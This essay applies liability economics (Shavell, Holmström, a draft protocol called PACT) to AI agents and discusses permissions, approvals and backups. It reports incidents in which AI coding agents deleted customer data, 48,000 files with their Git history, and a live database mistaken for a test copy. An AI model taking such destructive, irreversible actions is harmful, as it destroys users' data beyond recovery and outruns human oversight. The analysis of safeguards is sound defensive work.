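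In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. Anyone who checked the database afterwards would have noticed the loss, but rejecting the agent's work would not have brought the data back.

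Both accounts come from the people who lost the data, who may have left out some of their own mistakes. But whoever was at fault, the deletions happened so fast that a supervisor who read the agent's log every five minutes would have been too late to stop either one.

### When the harm is more than the agent can pay

The firm could refuse to pay for any job in which the agent destroys data, and demand compensation from the provider. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this may not be enough. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage like one that causes $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

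Suppose an agent could cause harm worth 1,000, and its provider can lose at most 20. Skipping a precaution saves the provider 5 but raises the risk of harm from 1% to 2%. Expected harm rises by 10, twice what the provider saves. But even if a court always holds the provider liable, its expected loss rises by only 0.20, so it still gains 4.80 by skipping the precaution.

The provider has a stronger incentive to take the precaution if it is liable only when it was careless. Under this rule, called negligence, taking the precaution removes its liability completely. Under strict liability, where the provider pays for any harm it causes, the precaution only makes a payment less likely. The table shows what the provider gains by skipping the precaution.

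| Most the provider can lose | Gain under strict liability | Gain under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.80 | 4.60 |
| 250 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | −5 |
| 1,000 | −5 | −15 |

A negligence rule halves the amount that the provider must have at stake, from 500 to 250. But to apply it, a court needs evidence of how the provider worked, which judging only the result was supposed to make unnecessary. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that US courts usually apply strict liability to products and negligence to services, and that software has features of both.

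Large AI companies can lose far more than 20. But if a company's contract limits its liability to the fee, it has the same incentive towards that customer as a poor company, apart from any damage to its reputation.

Insurance could cover the rest of the harm, but a provider with little to lose has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for the careful provider would be 10, while its expected loss without insurance would be only 0.20. Almost all of the premium would cover harm that the provider would otherwise never have to pay for.

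The law could require insurance. If the insurer can tell whether a provider takes the precaution, it will charge 10 to those that do and 20 to those that don't, which makes the precaution worth its cost of 5. If the insurer can't tell, every provider pays the same premium and none has a reason to take the precaution. Compulsory insurance can then make things worse, because a provider with 600 at stake would have taken the precaution without insurance but would skip it with full cover.

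Shavell observes that insurers can verify safety devices more easily than behaviour. For AI agents, this suggests basing premiums on precautions an insurer can inspect, such as separate backups and restricted access. It would be much harder to assess how carefully an agent interprets its instructions.

The law could instead admit only providers with enough assets, or require a large deposit. Shavell objects that this shuts out parties who could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. In the example, a provider would need 500 to take part under strict liability, although the expected harm from careful work is only 10.

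### One result from several agents

An agent can also pass parts of the job to other agents. One might look up the tax rates, another might write the refund rules, and a third might write the rules for foreign deliveries. The firm receives a single module. If it fails, the firm can't tell whose part caused the failure.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies how sharing output affects incentives. Suppose three providers each supply one of these agents and divide the value of the module equally. Taking care costs each provider 4 and adds 10 to the module's value. A provider that spends 4 on care gets back only 3.33, so none of them takes care, although together they would gain 18 if they all did.

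Dividing the value differently doesn't solve the problem, because each of the three providers needs at least 40% to make care worthwhile, which adds up to 120%. Rasmusen (1987) states Holmström's general result that no contract dividing all of a team's output among its members can get them to choose the efficient amount of effort.

Holmström's solution is to have a principal outside the team run a scheme in which the payments don't have to add up to the output. A right to reject can create such a scheme. If the firm pays each provider 10 for a fully sound module and nothing otherwise, a provider that skimps saves 4 but loses 10.

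This works less well when careful work sometimes fails. Suppose each part is sound 90% of the time with care and 40% without, care costs 10, and the firm accepts the module only if all three parts are sound. With a separate check on each part, the fee would have to be 20, as before. With one check on the whole module, the fee needed depends on whether the other two providers take care.

- If both are careful, their parts are sound 81% of the time, and a fee of about 25 is enough.
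- If both are careless, their parts are sound only 16% of the time, and the fee would have to be 125.

At a fee of 25, each provider has a reason to take care only if it expects the others to, so it would be stable for all three to be careful or for all three to be careless. Even if all three are careful, each goes unpaid 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the firm judges each part separately.

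The firm can hold one lead agent responsible instead of dealing with all three. Gabison and Xian argue that making only the lead agent liable doesn't give anyone an incentive to improve the others. That is true if none of the loss is passed on to the others' suppliers. But a lead agent's provider that bears the loss can replace a bad supplier or refuse to pay it, if it can identify which one was bad.

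When an outsider suffers the harm and a court can't separate the causes, Gabison and Xian expect the court to hold each party liable for the entire amount. The victim can then collect from whichever party has money. But a small provider may still take risks, knowing that richer parties will pay.

### Splitting the task and passing on the liability

Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, in which a task is split repeatedly before anyone starts, until a test or a formal proof can verify each part. An agent may hand over a part only if somebody can verify its outcome precisely. For the tax module, this would mean judging each provider's work separately, which would give each provider its own reason to take care.

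Splitting a task means more checking, and some work can't be divided into parts that anyone can verify. Parts that pass their own checks can still fail when combined, so the firm also has to test the whole module, and somebody has to be responsible for how the parts fit.

Splitting the work into smaller tasks also does not prevent damage during the work. The developer who lost 48,000 files had already divided the recovery into eleven tasks, and the agent did the damage within one of them.

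*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to carry liability through a chain of agents. It is a draft by one independent author, not a standard, and Sharma knew of nobody exchanging messages under it. Each contract must state how much the seller deposits and the most the seller can be made to pay. In the draft's example, the seller deposits 18 on a price of 180.

The draft includes a test of whether a deposit is large enough. Let *P* be the price, *B* the deposit, *C* the cost of honest work and *d* the chance that someone proves bad work in time. If the buyer pays only after checking, honest work earns *P* − *C*. A seller that spends nothing expects (1 − *d*)*P* − *dB*. Honesty pays if

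*d*(*P* + *B*) ≥ *C*.

The buyer doesn't know *C*, but a sensible seller won't accept a job that costs more than *P*, so a deposit of at least *P*(1 − *d*)/*d* is always enough. A deposit of 18 on a price of 180 requires a detection rate of at least 91%. If buyers prove only half of the bad work, the deposit has to be 180.

This formula doesn't include the size of the possible harm. A deposit can be large enough to stop a seller from skimping on a job worth 180 but far too small to make it careful with a database worth 10,000. The draft leaves any loss above the contract's limit to the courts or other arrangements.

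In PACT's example of a chain of hires, A hires B for a job with a liability limit of 180, and B hires C and D with limits of 60 each. If C fails, B still owes A the full remedy and can recover at most 60 from C. If B didn't owe the full remedy, it could pass the risky work to a company with almost no money, let it fail and offer A only that company's small deposit.

The draft advises B to make sure its subcontractors' limits add up to at least its own, but doesn't require it. In the example, the limits add up to only 120, so B bears at least 60 of a full loss even if both subcontractors fail. B also can't recover its deposit until C's and D's contracts have closed, so long chains tie up money.

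For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Accepting liability protects the user only if the agent can pay. An agent with only 20 to lose can cover at most 20 of a 1,000 loss.

### Guarding the steps that can't be reversed

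Limited permissions work even if the provider has nothing to lose. The agent that deleted the 48,000 files needed to read the developer's originals but never to change them. With read-only access, it could have made the same mistake without destroying them.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 similarly mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. An agent without the password to the live database couldn't have destroyed it, even if it had made the same mistake.

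Tomašev and colleagues recommend that access expire when the task ends, and that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions that part needs. This limits the damage from a bad subcontractor the principal has never heard of. But some jobs require dangerous permissions, since an agent can't pay invoices without access to money. Read-only access also doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent that can read a secret can reveal it if it has any way to send messages.

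The principal can limit its monitoring to the remaining dangerous steps that it can't reverse. If an agent takes 400 steps and four of them delete, send or pay for something, a person can review those four in advance and ignore the rest. Tomašev and colleagues would require explicit confirmation before such steps, but warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

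The usefulness of an approval also depends on the information in the request. A developer asked to approve "clear the old test copy" would probably say yes. A request that listed 55,550 files, when the developer expected about 7,300, would have been much more likely to prevent the loss. The software should produce that list independently of the agent, because the agent's description will repeat any mistake the agent has made.

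Backups can make an otherwise irreversible step reversible, but they need to be out of the agent's reach. The developer's Git history didn't help because the agent destroyed it along with the files.

### Defects that appear after acceptance

Permissions don't help with a module that charges the wrong tax without anyone noticing. In PACT's worked example, a result can be challenged for one hour, after which the seller gets its deposit back. An hour may be long enough to rerun some tests, but a tax error could take months to appear. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering an agent's reputation score for errors discovered after the deadline, so a provider that wants more work still has a reason to fix them.

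The firm can limit its losses by accepting the module in stages. Suppose a fault would cost the firm $500,000 a year if the module handled every order. If the module handles only 1% of orders for the first two weeks, the fault costs about $190 in that time. If the firm finds the fault during the trial, it can reject the module before using it for all orders. The firm should also hold back part of the fee until the trial ends, so that the contractor still has money at stake.

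Trials mainly catch common faults. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 orders has only an 18% chance of including an affected order. A longer trial would catch more faults, but it would delay both the benefit of the new module and the contractor's payment.

The firm can also insure itself against losses that nobody else will pay for, much as drivers buy cover against uninsured motorists. Shavell notes that this compensates victims who know the risk and buy enough cover. This insurance doesn't make the provider more careful. An insurer might do more to prevent harm by refusing to cover a firm whose coding agent can delete its only backup.
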